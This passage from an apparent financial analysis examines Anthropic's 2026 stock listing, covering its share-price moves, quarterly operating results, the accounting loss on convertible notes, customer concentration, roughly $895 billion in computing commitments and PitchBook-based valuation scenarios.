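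The first day's prices come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), which notes that the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3% that day. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives the late-November low and links it to a wider fall in technology shares. The shares reached a record close on 3 December. A German market report, *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), suggests that Anthropic's coming entry into the Nasdaq 100 index could lift them further, since funds that track the index will have to buy them. The latest price, $114.44, is from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). It was 5.45% below the previous close, though the shares had touched their record that morning.

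At $114.44, Anthropic is worth about 2.6 times the $800 billion valuation the April bidders offered. Someone who had bought at that valuation would have only about 2.3 times their money, because roughly $144 billion of the increase is cash that later investors paid for new shares. The return would be somewhat lower if Anthropic also issued other shares.

### Profit and loss in 2026

The S-1 and its first amendment, filed on 2 November, disclosed the costs that had not been public in April. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest and gains or losses on investments and financing. Anthropic's preferred measure, adjusted margin, also leaves out pay in shares and certain charitable charges. The table uses the accounts as Rijo, Franzen and Nolan report them. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

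| 2026 | Operating result | As a share of revenue | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | −$1.67 billion | −35% | About −12% |
| April–June | +$0.97 billion | +8% | 19% |
| July–September | −$0.57 billion | −3% | 15% |

The case for the valuation rests mostly on the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million while still spending heavily on new models. Computing costs were 48% of revenue that quarter, down from 251% in the first quarter of 2025. Revenue had grown almost 15-fold in a year, while computing costs had grown only fourfold.

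This was better than outsiders had expected. In June, PitchBook was using a projection that computing would take 56 cents of each dollar in that quarter, and it already considered the fall from 71 cents in the first quarter one of the most important trends in Anthropic's figures.

PitchBook also saw grounds for suspicion in the first profitable quarter, which came just before the listing, while Anthropic was paying a discounted introductory rate for Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre it had rented in May. The full price of $1.25 billion a month was due to start in July, so PitchBook called the third quarter the real test.

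The result was mixed. Anthropic returned to an operating loss, and its amended filing, quoted by Rijo, gives two main reasons. It spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its long-term contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations.

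The donation charge had little to do with how the business performed. Without it, third-quarter operating profit would have been about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same share as in the second quarter. Such charges were small in the first half. On that basis, profitability held steady while revenue grew by almost half.

The short-term computing is a more serious cost, since Anthropic needed it to serve its customers. It took 29 cents of every dollar of revenue. The company says cheaper long-term capacity will replace it as new data centres open. If the same capacity had cost a quarter less, Anthropic would have saved $1.25 billion, more than twice its operating loss. But demand has outrun the company's plans before, and if that happens again, Anthropic will have to keep renting at short notice.

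The adjusted margin, which leaves out pay in shares, fell from 19% to 15%. The margin that includes this pay held steady at 8%, because the pay shrank relative to revenue. Shareholders have reason to prefer the margin that includes it, since each new share leaves the existing ones with a smaller part of the company. Anthropic paid its staff $2.2 billion in shares in the first half of 2026.

Cash flow partly supports the optimists. Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in net cash in the first half, although the company attributes part of the improvement to when customers paid it and when it paid suppliers. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is profitable and has spent very little of its investors' money, having raised $141 billion and still holding $131 billion in June. That is a fair description of the first half, but it is less convincing as a forecast because most of the computing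 Anthropic has agreed to buy had not yet been delivered.

### Why the net loss was $80.7 billion

Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, almost five times its revenue. About $72.4 billion of that came from a change in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments.

A convertible note starts as a loan that the investor can later exchange for shares. Until then it is a debt, and under the accounting method Anthropic used, the company has to restate the debt's value as its share price changes. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion on a note that converts into shares worth $1 billion at the time. If the share price triples, the note is worth $3 billion, and the company records the extra $2 billion as a loss, although it has paid nothing and will settle the debt by issuing shares.

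A rise in the valuation therefore increases the reported loss. Anthropic's valuation rose from under $400 billion to $965 billion between January and June, which caused the loss on the notes. Franzen identifies another $8.7 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments. The operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, less than 1% of the net loss.

The same effect appears in the other periods. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, puts the 2025 loss at $42 billion, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. The remaining loss of about $8 billion matches the operating loss of more than $8 billion that Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. Nolan reports a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter of 2026, again mostly from the notes.

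The $80.7 billion loss is not evidence that the valuation was too high, because it resulted mainly from the valuation rising. The notes did have a cost for the other shareholders, who gave up shares that turned out to be worth far more than the cash Anthropic got for them. But they gave up those shares when the company issued the notes, and the cost appeared in the accounts only later. The 2025 operating loss is different because Anthropic actually spent about $8 billion more than it earned that year, on revenue of $4.6 billion.

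### Customers who can leave

Two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to Reuters' account of the draft filing, which the Chinese technology site 量子位 relays in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026). That is about $550 million each. Anthropic didn't name them. When The Information reported earlier on two similarly large customers, some investors guessed that they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both tools also sell rival models, so if the guess is right, these customers could steer their users away from Claude without closing a product.

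Anthropic has become less dependent on its largest customers. Two customers made up 24% of revenue in 2025, while the five largest made up about 25% in the first nine months of 2026. But a customer with 5% of sales in the third quarter of 2026 brought in about $850 million in those three months, more than either of the top two customers in 2025 paid that whole year.

Many of the large customers could also cut their spending at will, a freedom that Anthropic's own suppliers had not given it.

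### The computing commitments

By early November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Reports of the draft filing in September had put the figure at $518 billion. Franzen reports that one equipment lease carries $125.2 billion of rent over five years, and that Anthropic warned that missing some of its obligations could trigger defaults under other agreements.

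The total is easy to misread, because the payments stretch over about two decades and some of them may never fall due. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), an investment firm's note that draws on CNBC, Reuters and Renaissance Capital, breaks it down:

- **Due within twelve months of 30 September 2026:** about $69.8 billion.
- **Expected before the end of 2030:** nearly half of the total.
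- **Subject to termination rights or unmet conditions:** about $213.8 billion.

Anthropic can pay the first year's bill. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the listing added $79.4 billion. Together these would cover three years at $69.8 billion a year, even if revenue only covered its other costs.

After that, Anthropic has to grow to keep its computing costs in proportion to its revenue. Nearly half of the $895.4 billion is at most about $440 billion, or a little over $100 billion a year until the end of 2030. If computing stayed at 48% of revenue, Anthropic would need average revenue of roughly $215 billion a year, about 2.7 times its annualized revenue of $81 billion in October.

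That may seem small compared with Anthropic's 2.4-fold revenue growth in the second quarter, but growth slowed in the third. Anthropic had too little capacity in April, but with these commitments it now risks paying for unused machines if demand falls short.

Buying less would also have been risky, as the cost of short-term capacity in the third quarter showed. The commitments are therefore a reasonable response to strong demand, but they make Anthropic's profits much more sensitive to forecasting errors.

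### Paying more later and being right

Investors who bought in the May round or at the listing price valued Anthropic above $800 billion. Even at its November low of $73.85 a share, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion, so an investor who had accepted the April terms could have resold at a profit. That doesn't show the April price was justified, because a share's value depends on what the company will eventually earn for its owners, and the later buyers were guessing about that too.

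PitchBook worked backwards from the May price to the earnings it required. The note assumes that investors want a return of 12% a year and that Anthropic's free cash flow, the cash left after all its spending, grows by 3% a year after 2030. The standard formula is then:

**value in 2030 = free cash flow ÷ (12% − 3%)**

A free cash flow of $130 billion gives a value of about $1.4 trillion in 2030. Discounting that at 12% a year for four years gives about $920 billion, close to the May valuation. PitchBook puts the required cash flow at $120 billion to $135 billion and assumes that a mature Anthropic would keep 30% to 35% of its revenue as free cash. The next table gives PitchBook's result for May and scales it proportionally for the other prices.

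| Valuation | Free cash flow needed in 2030 | Revenue needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| $800 billion (April offers) | $100–112 billion | $290–370 billion |
| $965 billion (May round) | $120–135 billion | $345–450 billion |
| $1.5 trillion (listing) | $190–210 billion | $540–700 billion |
| $2.1 trillion (4 December) | $260–290 billion | $740–960 billion |

In April, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $30 billion and would have had to grow almost tenfold by 2030 to reach the bottom of the range for an $800 billion valuation. By the end of October it was $81 billion and still had to grow about 3.6-fold. The offers were a bet on growth, and a good part of that growth came within seven months, so the revenue results support them.

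The results on margins are less complete. PitchBook's analysis depended on Anthropic keeping 40% to 50% of its revenue after computing costs. The company kept 52% in the second quarter, if all its computing counts as a cost of sales. In the third quarter, expensive short-term capacity pushed the adjusted margin down again. The accounts do not yet show free cash flow near 30% to 35% of revenue, which is what remains after salaries, taxes and new equipment as well.

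PitchBook's own estimate of fair value in its middle scenario was $550 billion to $875 billion, a range that includes the $800 billion offers made in April. Its low scenario, in which less than 35% of revenue was left after computing costs, gave $180 billion to $290 billion, and its high scenario gave $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion. The current share price implies a valuation above all three ranges. PitchBook's estimates now look too cautious on revenue, at least for this year. It expected $35 billion to $44 billion of recorded revenue in 2026, but Anthropic had $33.2 billion after nine months and would add about $20 billion by the end of the year if it only held October's rate. The ranges are also very sensitive to their assumptions. If investors wanted a return of 10% a year instead of 12%, the same cash flow in 2030 would be worth about 38% more.

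Investors in the market have been just as uncertain about Anthropic's value. Between the November low and the record on 4 December, it rose by about $900 billion, more than the company's entire valuation in the April offers. Anthropic published no new quarterly accounts in that period. At least one of the two prices must have been far from the company's eventual worth, and both came from a much deeper market than the one in which a few funds made their April offers.

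An investor who bought at an $800 billion valuation in April and sold in December would have more than doubled their money. If competition then drives prices down and margins end up in PitchBook's low scenario, the April valuation will have been about three times too high, and the December buyer will take the loss.
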